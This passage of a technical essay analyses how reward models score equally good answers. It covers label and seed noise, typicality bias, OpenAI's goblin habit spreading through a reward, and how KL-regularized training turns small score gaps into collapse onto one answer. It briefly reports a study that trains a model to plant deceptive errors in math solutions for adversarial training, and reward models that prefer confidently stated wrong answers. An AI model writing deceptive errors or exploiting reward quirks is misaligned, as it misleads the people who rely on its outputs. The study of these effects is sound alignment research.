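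The simple model with two levels and uniform errors predicts similar numbers. Scores at the two levels together cover a range of 2s, so a tolerance of 10% of the range is 0.2s. The formulas then give a specificity of 36% and a discriminative ability of 98%. But in the model, the best tolerance is a third of the range, while 10% usually worked best for the raw scores.

Their specificity figures also include pairs of wrong answers, which they assume are equally bad. That assumption is doubtful, because "Brown" is at least a color, and a reward model that scores it above "Tuesday" is arguably responding to a real difference. On a prompt with one correct answer and three wrong ones, every supposedly equal pair consists of wrong answers. Separate figures for correct answers would be a cleaner test, and they could be higher or lower than those in the table. The margin ignores differences among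 wrong answers, so it avoids this problem, and it also shows that large gaps between correct answers are common.

The combined Ties scores are hard to compare across papers. Viswanathan and colleagues calculate 49.4 for ArmoRM, while Malik and colleagues list 66.3, so the two groups must have scored the prompts differently.

A low score on Ties may also matter little in some uses. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers (16 in this case) and the reward model picks one. The overall RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on tasks such as mathematics and coding, but the Ties score correlated less strongly. They explain that these tasks don't directly test the skill that Ties measures. If any correct solution gets full marks, an arbitrary choice between two correct solutions doesn't lower the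 score.

### Scores that tie often and scores that almost never tie

A reward model that outputs decimals can record very small differences, whether or not they are meaningful. Language models used as judges often give whole-number ratings instead. Malik and colleagues noticed that judges rating answers from 1 to 10 tend to give the same rating to several answers to a prompt.

Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAREWARD*, compiled a benchmark of 3,056 comparisons between research proposals, using peer reviews, citation counts or expert judgments to decide which proposal is better. They tested 21 scorers that rate one proposal at a time and counted how often each gave both proposals the same score. Judges restricted to whole numbers often tied in more than 40% to 60% of comparisons. The two reward models that the researchers trained themselves, which output decimals, tied in at most 1.14%.

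A tie rate of 50% is high for a ten-point scale. If a judge used all ten ratings equally often and independently, only 10% of pairs would tie, compared with 50% if it used just two ratings in the same way.

These tie rates measure the resolution of the scores, not their specificity. Every comparison in the benchmark has a designated winner, so a tie is a failure to tell two proposals apart, and Xin and colleagues treat lower rates as better. On the Ties prompts, equal scores for two correct answers would count as a success. A judge that rates nearly everything 7 would produce many ties on both benchmarks, but it couldn't tell which answers are equally good.

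High resolution does not guarantee useful differences either. On pairs of accepted and rejected conference submissions, Skywork V2 scored the accepted one higher 50.4% of the time and ArmoRM 48.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5, asked for whole-number ratings, reached 58.0%, with each tie counted as half a point. The better of the two specially trained reward models reached 67.8%. Skywork V2 and ArmoRM were trained on general preferences, so research proposals are a hard test for them. Training with either one would still reward the higher-scoring proposal, although the order of the scores on these pairs was almost unrelated to the reviewers' decisions.

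The labels are imperfect. Two annotators read the proposals for 200 comparisons without knowing the outcomes, and their top choice matched the benchmark's in 84.5% of cases, which leaves plenty of room to score above 50%.

Counting a tie as half a point can also understate how well a coarse judge tells answers apart. Suppose a judge ties on half the pairs and has an accuracy of 60%. The ties contribute 25 percentage points, and the other 35 come from the pairs it separated, so it was right on 70% of those. Whether this judge is better than one that separates every pair with 60% accuracy depends on how training handles ties.

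### Comparing scores with 25 human ratings

We need people's opinions to judge metaphors and other open-ended writing, whereas anyone can check an answer about rainbow colors. Jiang and colleagues collected an unusually large number of opinions per answer. For 50 open-ended prompts with 15 responses each, they had 25 people rate every response from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. For 500 pairs of responses, 25 people also said which response they preferred and how strongly. Raters often disagreed, and on some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly across the options.

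The researchers compared the average human ratings with scores from six leading reward models, scores from language-model judges, and the probabilities that various language models assigned to each response. They calculated the correlations for all responses, for responses of similar quality, and for responses on which raters disagreed.

To select individual responses of similar quality, they removed those with ratings more than k interquartile ranges above or below the middle half of the data, for values of k from 0.5 to 3. For pairs, they ranked each pair by how many raters had called its responses similar and kept the top 60% to 95%. To find responses that divided people, they calculated the entropy of each response's 25 ratings, which is highest when the ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, and kept the top 2% to 16%. For pairs, they kept the 60% to 95% with the most disagreement.

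The reward models' scores correlated less with human ratings in both kinds of subset, for single responses and for pairs. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that reward models are poorly calibrated when several answers are about equally good.

Some of the fall in correlation would happen with any imperfect scorer. Suppose a reward model's score is the average human rating plus an error that varies as much as the ratings do. The correlation between scores and ratings is then 0.71. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, the strictest filter for similar quality keeps about 82% of the responses, and the correlation among them is 0.57. The reward model's errors are no larger on these responses, but the ratings differ less, so the same errors lower the correlation more.

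The same problem affects responses that divided the raters. If people spread their ratings evenly from 1 to 5, the average is 3, so the responses whose ratings have the highest entropy tend to have similar averages. The samples are also small. The top 2% of 750 responses is only 15, too few to estimate a correlation precisely.

Even 25 ratings per response leave some doubt about which response people prefer. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two average ratings has a standard error of about 0.28. Two responses whose true averages are 0.2 apart could easily be ranked in the wrong order, and a reward model can't correlate well with a ranking that is partly chance.

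A correlation also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, since multiplying every score by 100 would leave it unchanged. To estimate specificity from these data, one could compare the score gaps in pairs that most raters called similar with the gaps in pairs where most raters agreed on a winner. If the gaps were about the same size, the reward model would be treating matters of taste like clear differences in quality. The study's correlations are consistent with that possibility, but also with a reward model that gave similar responses only slightly different scores.

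### When raters disagree

To measure specificity, we have to assume that we know which answers are equally good. That assumption is fairly safe for rainbow colors and less safe for metaphors about time. Even with colors, someone choosing an example for a small child might reasonably prefer red to indigo.

Viswanathan and colleagues argue that people should usually, on average, prefer equally useful answers equally. Where they don't, the authors attribute the difference to "rating indeterminacy", meaning that it comes from personal context, subjective interpretation or harmful bias, not from an objective difference in quality.

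This groups very different preferences together. Preferring a confident tone because it sounds like a man may be a bias that we want a reward model to ignore. But if a reader prefers the weaver because their mother wove cloth, that preference is personal, not mistaken. The weaver is the better answer for that reader, and a score that rates it equal to the river misses this.

An ordinary reward model, however, has to give the weaver metaphor the same score for every reader. If half the readers prefer each metaphor, any gap between the scores is wrong for half of them. Their preferences are a reason to give the reward model more information about the reader, or to let the policy offer both metaphors, but not to score one metaphor higher for everyone.

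An uneven split among readers gives some reason to score the answers differently. Suppose 15 of 25 readers prefer the river metaphor. If the policy can give only one metaphor and knows nothing about the reader, always choosing the river pleases 15 of them, while tossing a coin pleases 12.5 on average. A slightly higher score for the river would then reflect a real difference in readers' preferences. With a split of 13 to 12, always choosing the river pleases only half a reader more on average than tossing a coin, and the other 12 never get the metaphor they prefer.

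These cases are also hard to tell apart. If 25 people with no preference choose at random, they will split 15 to 10 or more unevenly 42% of the time. It takes about 2,400 people to reduce the margin of error to two percentage points, which is enough to tell a 52 to 48 preference from an even split. In practice, answers are often called "equally good" because a study was too small to detect a difference.

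An average also can't distinguish a metaphor that everyone rates 3 from one that half the readers rate 1 and half rate 5. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) learns a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A distribution could show that the two metaphors are different, but it wouldn't identify which readers would give the second one a 5.

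## Where the small score differences come from

Suppose a reward model scores a river metaphor 0.2 above an equally good weaver metaphor. If we train the reward model again and the gap vanishes or changes sign, it was noise. If the gap comes back at about the same size, it is a bias that something in the raters or the starting model produces every time.

Whether a score gap counts as noise depends on how much of the process we repeat. A new random seed changes the order of the training examples and the starting values of the layer that produces the score. Developers could also collect new labels from the same kind of raters, or start from a different base model (the pretrained language model they turn into a reward model). The table shows which gaps we would expect to see again.

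| Cause of the gap | New seed | New seed and labels | New seed, labels and base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness in training | changes | changes | changes |
| Chance in the labels | returns | changes | changes |
| Preferences of the base model | returns | returns | changes |
| Tastes that raters share | returns | returns | returns |

A single score difference can have all four causes at once. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned ordinary language models on the same instructions with three random seeds and measured their cognitive biases each time. Some biases appeared with every seed, while others were near zero with one seed and much larger with another.

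### Chance in the labels

If n raters have no preference between two metaphors and each picks the river with probability ½, the share p who pick it has a standard error of 1/(2√n). The best-fitting gap, log(p / (1 − p)), changes four times as fast as p when p is near ½. The standard error of the fitted gap is therefore

4 × 1/(2√n) = 2/√n

| Raters | Standard error of the gap | Split one standard error from even | Chance of an exact tie |
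|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | about 6.6 to 3.4 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 55 to 45 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 5,050 to 4,950 | 0.8% |

More raters make the gap smaller, but they also make a gap of exactly zero less likely. The formula is only approximate for small groups. With ten raters, a 7 to 3 split gives a gap of 0.85. About once in 500 times, all ten agree, and then no finite gap fits best.

Preference datasets often have far fewer labels per pair. MultiPref, for example, has four annotations for each comparison, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Four raters who have no preference and pick at random split evenly only 37.5% of the time. Half the time they split 3 to 1, and the best-fitting score gap is then 1.1, as if 75% of people preferred the winner.

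Collecting more labels reduces this noise slowly. It takes 2,500 labels on a single pair to reduce the standard error to 0.04, the KL coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*, and 4 million to reduce it to 0.001, the smaller coefficient that GX-Chen and colleagues call common.

However, a reward model fits all the pairs with the same parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences. How precisely the model estimates a feature's effect therefore depends on the number of comparisons that involve that feature. Suppose a dataset contains 100 comparisons between a river metaphor and some other metaphor, all worded differently, with one label each. If the raters are indifferent and the reward model learns a single number for "mentions a river", that number has a standard error of 0.2. The reward model adds that number to the score of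 every river metaphor, including those that nobody has labeled.

### Reward models that differ only in their seed

Reward models trained on identical labels also differ. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, again changing only the seed, to get 25 reward models for each task and size.

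The 25 models were almost equally accurate on new comparisons of the kind they had trained on. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. This held at every size, for summaries and for a chatbot's replies. Two random picks would differ 94% of the time, so the reward models still agreed much more often than they would by chance.

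Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often than those with different seeds. Some of the disagreement therefore came from quirks of individual pretraining runs. Every reward model built on the same run would share its quirks, which would disappear if the pretraining were repeated with a different seed. Disagreement also grew during RLHF, especially with a weak KL penalty, because the policy began to write answers unlike those in the preference data.

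We can't tell from these results how large the seed noise is between equally good answers, because the 16 candidates varied in quality. The winner could change either because the top few nearly tied or because one reward model made a serious mistake.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data, with the same settings and number of passes. The ten models gave widely varying scores to the same answer to a question about who created Superman. But the scores have no natural zero, so each answer's score could vary by several points across the models while the gap between any two answers stayed the same. Eisenstein and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero.

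Averaging several reward models reduces the noise. If a score gap consists of a bias of 0.1 and seed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, averaging nine independent reward models cuts the noise to 0.1 and leaves the bias unchanged. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging helped, and helped more when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. It did not remove errors that all the reward models shared, and chatbots trained against the combined scores still overused formulaic answer formats. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the number of reward models grows, training converges to the policy that is best for their average reward, including any bias they share.

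### Raters' preference for typical text

A taste for familiar wording is one bias that raters might share. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this taste decides between equally good answers and leads trained models to repeat themselves. Their argument goes as follows:

1. People prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. Psychologists have found, for example, that people like things more after seeing them often, and that they judge easily read statements as more truthful.
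2. The probability that a pretrained language model gives a text is a reasonable measure of how typical the text is, because pretraining teaches the model to predict an enormous amount of ordinary writing.
3. Raters therefore give typical answers some extra credit, beyond what their quality deserves.
4. On many prompts, such as requests for jokes or stories, a large number of answers are equally good.
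5. Among those answers, only the extra credit is left to set the order of the scores.

They write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

where r_true is the answer's real quality, α is the weight that raters give to typicality, and ε is an error that depends only on the prompt and so cancels in any comparison. If a and b are equally good, the gap between them is α · log(π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x)). The best policy then raises the reference probability of each equally good answer to the power 1 + α/β, so the answers that were already common gain the most.

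To test the third step, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each response's correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They fitted a logistic regression to see whether the response with the higher average log-probability per token also had the higher helpfulness rating.

The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An α of 0.57 means that a response whose log-probability is higher by 1 per token wins 64% of the time. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for differences in correctness lowered the estimates to 0.46 and 0.49.

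Two equally correct explanations can still differ in quality. The clearer one may be both more predictable and more helpful, and the regression would then count the raters' preference for clarity as a bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites earlier work in which the quality of generated text fell at both ends of the probability range. At the improbable end, a preference for more typical text is often just a preference for text that makes sense.

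Length could also account for part of the estimate, since the regression doesn't control for it. The first words of a text are the hardest to predict, so short texts tend to have a lower average probability per token. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's work, a one-word story, "Silence", scored as extremely surprising. They fixed most of the problem by showing the model the writing prompt first, and they also controlled for length when they studied judges' preferences. If HelpSteer's raters liked longer answers for their detail, α could partly reflect that preference.

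The measured coefficients also can't be put directly into the formula for the best policy, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, while the regression uses the average per token. With β = 0.05, putting 0.57 into 1 + α/β gives an exponent above 12, which would nearly eliminate every answer but the most typical. For responses of equal length, we should first divide α by the number of tokens. The exponent is then about 2.1 for responses of 10 tokens and 1.1 for responses of 100. The answers most likely under the reference policy still gain probability, but for long answers the effect is much weaker than the raw coefficient would imply.

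Zhang and colleagues also used five base models to test how often the preferred response was the more probable one in four other preference datasets. It was more probable 54% to 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is weaker evidence, because most of these datasets lack separate correctness ratings, and the preferred responses may be more probable simply because they are better. The labels in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, come from GPT-4, so they are little evidence of human taste.

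If preference data taught models to favor typical text, we might expect a model's judgments to shift toward it during training. Nik Khah and Bahreini looked for such a shift in two families of open models with 7 billion parameters. They had the model from each training stage write short stories and judge pairs of stories written by the other family. The stories became more predictable after training. Their surprisal per token, measured with the other family's base model, fell by 7% to 9% in one family and about 24% in the other.

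Training barely changed the judging. No trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point, although the data can't rule out growth of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. Before this training, one family's judge favored predictable stories by about 6 points for each unit of log-probability per token. The other family's judge slightly favored less predictable stories, by an amount that could be chance. For comparison, the HelpSteer estimate of 0.57 corresponds to about 14 points per unit when two answers are otherwise even. The judges were language models asked which story was better, not reward models, so we can't tell from this study what a reward model would have learned from the same data.

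Some of the loss of variety happens before any reward model is involved. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment, nearly all the drop in surprise came during instruction fine-tuning, when the models learned to imitate example answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, report from earlier work that some model families lose most of their diversity at this stage and others during preference training. They also note that a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the raters' typicality bias. More data would measure that bias more precisely but not remove it.

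There is evidence of a preference for probable text in HelpSteer's ratings, but it doesn't yet show how much of that preference would remain between two answers that readers consider equally good in every respect, such as two metaphors about time.

### Preferences inherited from the base model

A reward model could also favor typical text without learning to do so from raters. In their study of one-word answers, Christian and colleagues compared each word's score with how common it is in English. Common words tended to score higher on eight of the ten reward models when the question asked for the greatest thing ever, and on seven when it asked for the worst. Positive words are more common in general, so the researchers also controlled for how positive each word is. With that control, the effect was significant on five models for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suggest that the base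 model's word probabilities carry over into the reward model's scores.

In a follow-up study, Christian and colleagues tested directly whether preferences carry over from the starting model by training reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same preference data and settings. At the start, the two differed in the same way as the ten existing reward models, with Llama favoring words about achievement and freedom and Gemma favoring words about relationships. Training used about 77,000 comparisons. The difference shrank early on, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through.

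In a series of runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data reduced the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, and roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of it. But reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000. Two publicly available reward models from another group showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method deliberately preserves more of the base model.

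The same difference appears in the word probabilities of the original pretrained models, before any instruction fine-tuning. Christian and colleagues also compared 21 combinations of instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models of various sizes. In every combination, Llama relatively favored "Freedom" and Gemma relatively favored "Love", and the contrast generally grew with model size. Differences in random seed would not produce such a consistent pattern.

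A question about the greatest thing ever has no single correct answer. Two companies could train reward models on the same labels with the same method and still favor different answers, such as "love" and "freedom", because they started from different models.

Other biases appear across different base models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, three of which came from the same training pipeline but had different base models. All five scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". The effect of length varied. An older reward model favored wordy solutions to math problems, while several newer ones penalized them, even when the wordy solution was correct and the concise one was wrong. The newer models' developers had curated their data to remove the preference for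 long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' odd habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company looked into it, but the numbers didn't seem alarming at the time. After GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became much more common, usually in metaphors.

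The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for ChatGPT, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

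The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but the habit also spread to answers without those instructions. As creature words became more common in Nerdy samples during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for later fine-tuning, so a habit that was rewarded once can appear in the examples that the next model imitates. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and a further search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

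In March, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favored mentions of creatures, and it filtered creature words out of training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblin mentions, so the company added an instruction to limit them in Codex, its coding tool.

The case shows how the effect of a consistent preference for a minor detail can accumulate until users notice it, even when nobody intended it. The compared answers may not have been equally good, though, because the personality's instructions asked for playful language and a goblin metaphor may sometimes have been the more playful answer. The 76.2% figure measures how often the score difference was positive, and OpenAI doesn't report how large the differences were. The reuse of outputs may also have caused much of the amplification.

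### Errors on one response and errors on a whole class

The goblin reward applied to thousands of different sentences because they had a word in common. That matters because training rarely sees the same long response twice. For equally good answers, we can write the score of a response y in semantic class c as

r(y) = q + b_c + e_y

Here q is the quality that all the answers share, b_c is an offset that every response in the class receives, and e_y is an error specific to one wording. Suppose the river class has an offset 0.1 higher than the weaver class, and the errors on individual wordings are independent with a standard deviation of 1. A single river metaphor then outscores a single weaver metaphor only 53% of the time. If we average m different wordings from each class, the expected difference between the averages is still 0.1, but its standard deviation is √(2/m). With 200 wordings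 from each class, the standard deviation is 0.1, as large as the expected difference. With 20,000 it is 0.01, small enough to make the river class's advantage clear.

Over many samples, a small score gap between classes of answers can matter more than much larger errors on single responses. The error on any one wording is fixed, so errors cancel only if the policy keeps producing different wordings. A one-word answer has few wordings to average over, and a policy that has settled on one sentence keeps receiving that sentence's error.

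In their theory, Banerjee and colleagues assume that the errors on different responses are independent. This simplifies the mathematics, but it is unlikely to hold for two river metaphors, which share an idea and much of their vocabulary. Typicality can also favor a whole class of responses, if sentences about rivers are on average more probable than sentences about weavers.

Noise from labels or seeds can do the same. In the example with 100 labels, the number the reward model learned for "mentions a river" came from chance, and a new set of labels might have reversed its sign. But a policy usually trains against one reward model, so every river metaphor gets the same accidental bonus or penalty for the whole run.

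## How a small score difference changes the best policy

An accidental bonus for river metaphors is harmless unless it changes the policy during training. The size of that change depends on the KL coefficient β, and we can calculate it exactly for a policy that fully maximizes the usual objective.

### Deriving the best policy

For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ], summed over all responses y

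Its maximum follows in four steps:

1. Define a policy π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z. The constant Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all responses, so the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β · log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z.
3. Put this expression in place of r(y) in the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).
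4. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. J is therefore largest when π = π*, and no other policy does as well.

The formula is much older than chatbots, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a similarly short proof and traces the result through statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann distribution, and control theory.

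To compare two answers a and b, divide one probability by the other. Z cancels, and the log-odds are

log( π*(a) / π*(b) ) = log( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ) + δ/β

where δ = r(a) − r(b) is the reward gap. No other answer affects these odds.

GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) describe two cases. If the rewards are equal, δ/β is zero and the odds stay the same as in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. If the rewards differ, the odds change by a factor of e^(δ/β), which grows exponentially with the gap. In their example, two answers start out equally probable and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.001, the higher-scoring answer becomes e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43, times as probable as the other.

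Yet people would pick that answer only 52.5% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, their odds of picking it are e^δ, so the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds by e^δ raised to the power 1/β. A 52 to 48 preference multiplies the reference odds by about 5 at β = 0.05 and about 3,000 at β = 0.01.

| Gap | Change in the odds | Share of the higher-scoring answer, if the two start even |
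|---|---|---|
| 0.1 β | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 0.5 β | 1.6 times | 62% |
| β | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 3 β | 20 times | 95% |
| 5 β | 148 times | 99.3% |
| 10 β | 22,000 times | 99.995% |

A score gap well under β has little effect, while a gap of several β largely decides the answer. The effect depends on the ratio of the gap to β. Multiplying every score by ten is the same as dividing β by ten, so whether a gap of 0.05 is small depends on β.

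The reference policy's preference for one answer can offset a higher reward for another. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two answers end up equally probable when the gap between their rewards equals β times the difference between their reference log-probabilities. In one of their simulations, a common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one had a reward of 1. Their reference log-probabilities were about −4.05 and −5.95, so the rarer answer should become the more probable one once β falls below 0.25 / 1.9, or about 0.132. In the simulation, this switch happened between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

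### Four equally good metaphors

Suppose the reference policy can give only four responses, each a different metaphor for time, and all four are equally good. A reward model gives them slightly different scores. The last three columns show each metaphor's probability under the best policy.

| Metaphor | Reference probability | Score | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.4 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.012 | 4 × 10^−22 |
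| Thief | 0.3 | 2.02 | 0.30 | 0.068 | 1 × 10^−13 |
| Weaver | 0.2 | 2.05 | 0.27 | 0.911 | almost 1 |
| Glacier | 0.1 | 2.01 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 2 × 10^−18 |

The largest score gap, 0.05, means people would choose the weaver over the river 51.2% of the time. At β = 0.1, the weaver's share rises from 20% to 27%, but the river is still the most common. The weaver becomes the most common once β falls below about 0.072. At β = 0.01 it has 91% of the probability, and at β = 0.001 the other three have almost none.

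As β gets smaller, variety rises slightly and then falls. The effective number of answers is 3.60 under the reference policy and 3.67 at β = 0.1, because the score gap first raises the probability of a metaphor that the reference policy used less often. The effective number then drops to 1.44 at β = 0.01. If the river metaphor had received the highest score, the gap would have reduced variety from the start.

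The policy also gains very little in return, with its average score rising only from 2.017 to 2.047 at β = 0.01. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a difference of 0.03 means people would prefer the higher-scoring answer in fewer than 51 out of 100 comparisons, where chance would give 50.

In practice, a metaphor can be worded in many ways, and the formula applies to each wording separately. A class's share is the sum over its wordings, so it depends on both the average and the spread of their scores. If the scores within a class follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the class gains an extra factor of e^(s²/(2β²)). Suppose β = 0.1 and two classes have the same average score, but the standard deviation is 0.1 in one and 0.2 in the other. The larger spread in the second class multiplies its odds against the first by about 4.5, because the best policy shifts toward the highest-scoring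 wordings. If both classes have the same spread, this factor cancels, and the class odds follow the same rule as the odds of two single answers.

### How many labels it takes to keep noise below β

Label noise alone can produce gaps this large. When raters are indifferent between two answers, the gap fitted from n labels on that pair has a standard error of 2/√n. Keeping that error below β takes about 4/β² labels, which is 400 at β = 0.1 and 40,000 at β = 0.01.

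Even with 40,000 labels and β = 0.01, chance makes the score gap larger than β in about a third of pairs of equally good answers, and the best policy changes the odds in those pairs by a factor of more than 2.7. Limiting the typical change in odds to about 10% would take 4 million labels, a hundred times as many. With only 100 labels, the typical gap due to chance is 0.2, which changes the odds by a factor of nearly 500 million.

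The 40,000 labels don't all have to be about the same pair, because a reward model pools comparisons. But they would still be more than half of the comparisons, across all subjects, that Christian and colleagues used to train each of their reward models.

Raising β reduces the effect of label noise on the choice between equally good answers, and it is easier than collecting more labels. At β = 0.2, the noise from 100 labels would typically change the odds by a factor of 2.7, while a clear preference of 73 to 27 would change them by a factor of 148. But a higher β also makes it harder for training to favor good answers that the reference policy rarely gives. An answer that starts out a million times less probable than a worse one needs a score lead of 13.8β to become equally probable. At β = 0.2 that lead is 2.8, which corresponds to a preference of about 94 to 6, while at β = 0.001 it is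 only 0.014.

### Without a penalty, any gap decides

If β is zero, the objective is only the average score, so any policy that always gives a highest-scoring answer is a best policy. If four metaphors tie for the highest score, every way of dividing the probability among them is equally good. But if one of them scores even slightly higher than the others, the only best policy is to give that one every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward one answer to maximizing average reward itself, and says that the KL penalty only counteracts this pressure and needs careful tuning.

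Xu (2025) studies this sudden change mathematically in *The Policy Cliff*. Suppose m actions tie for best and the policy divides its probability equally among them. A tiny change in the reward that favors one of them moves (m − 1)/m of the probability to that action, which is 75% for four actions. That share doesn't shrink as the change in reward gets smaller. But the highest achievable value changes only in proportion to the change in reward, so a developer who watched only the average score would hardly notice the shift.

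Xu proves in a tie-breaker proposition that an arbitrarily small change in reward can be enough to change the best policy. Suppose two next tokens are both optimal at the same point in a response. For any positive number ε, there is another reward function that differs from the original by at most ε everywhere and makes the second token strictly better than the first. Xu raises the second token's long-run value slightly and then derives a reward function that produces this value. If we treat a whole response as one choice, the proof is simpler because we can just add ε to the score of the response we want to favor.

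A small score change doesn't break a tie if it adds the same amount to every tied answer. The proposition applies to both good and bad tie-breaks, whether they come from label noise or from a bonus that a developer adds on purpose.

In one of Xu's examples, a reward checks only whether an answer is correct, so free text and JSON (a structured data format) can earn the same reward, and a small bonus for JSON makes it the better choice. In another, a small penalty for length favors the shortest of several correct solutions. Xu also discusses a length-control method by Aggarwal and Welleck that gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for every token by which the response misses a requested length. Models trained this way learned to follow the requested length, and they solved more problems than a model with a hard limit at the same token budgets.

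This penalty breaks ties only when the miss is small. Missing by 10 tokens subtracts 0.003 points, but missing by 1,000 subtracts 0.3, and missing by more than about 3,300 subtracts more than a correct answer adds.

If the reference policy writes JSON 1% of the time and the developer wants it 99% of the time, the log-odds must rise by 9.2. With a KL penalty of weight β, this requires a bonus of 9.2β, or 0.092 at β = 0.01. An accidental bonus of the same size for river metaphors would raise their log-odds by the same amount.

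Xu also trained a 72-billion-parameter model on prompts about safety, human values and general topics, with a separate reward model for each. A second run used the same data but a slightly modified safety reward model, and its results on several safety and values benchmarks were markedly different. This fits the theory, but separating the effect of the modification from ordinary variation between runs would require repeated runs with identical reward models. The two safety reward models might also have given very different scores on some prompts, in which case the change was not small for those prompts.

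### Nonzero probabilities can still be negligible

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a model to write deceptive errors into mathematical solutions. They argue that a KL penalty prevents the model from collapsing to a single answer or a few. If the reference policy gives every answer some probability, then so does the best policy, because e^(r/β) is always positive.

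Their premise is right and rules out a probability of exactly zero, but the probability can still be extremely small. In the example with four metaphors, the thief metaphor has a probability of about 1.4 × 10^−13 at β = 0.001. A chatbot that answered this prompt a billion times a day would take almost 20 years, on average, to produce it once. The river metaphor, which the reference policy gave 40% of the time, would take billions of years. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the best policy concentrates near the highest-scoring answers as β approaches zero.

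Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, for the strategies that models use to solve problems. For any share below 100%, the best strategy gets at least that share once the gap between the best and second-best rewards, divided by β, passes some finite threshold. Their theorem covers the KL penalty and one based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL.

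For the KL penalty, the log-odds rule gives a threshold, in units of β, equal to the log-odds of the desired share minus the log-odds of the reference share. An answer that starts at 20% is certain to reach 99% if it scores at least 6 β higher than every other answer. At β = 0.001, that is a lead of 0.006.

An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability, also weakens the effect of a score gap without removing it. Xu proves that with such a bonus the best policy changes continuously with the reward instead of jumping. For a single choice among responses, if no score changes by more than ε, at most a share ε/(2α) of the probability moves, where α is the weight of the bonus. With α = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, this limit is 25. Since a share can't exceed 1, the limit rules out nothing, and the policy can still change extremely steeply.

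When training uses both an entropy bonus and a KL penalty, a derivation by GX-Chen and colleagues implies that the log-odds become

( β · log( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ) + δ ) / (β + α)

When α and β are both 0.01, the weaver's share in the example falls from 91% to 67%. The bonus also shrinks the differences between the reference policy's probabilities, including those that favor good answers over bad ones.

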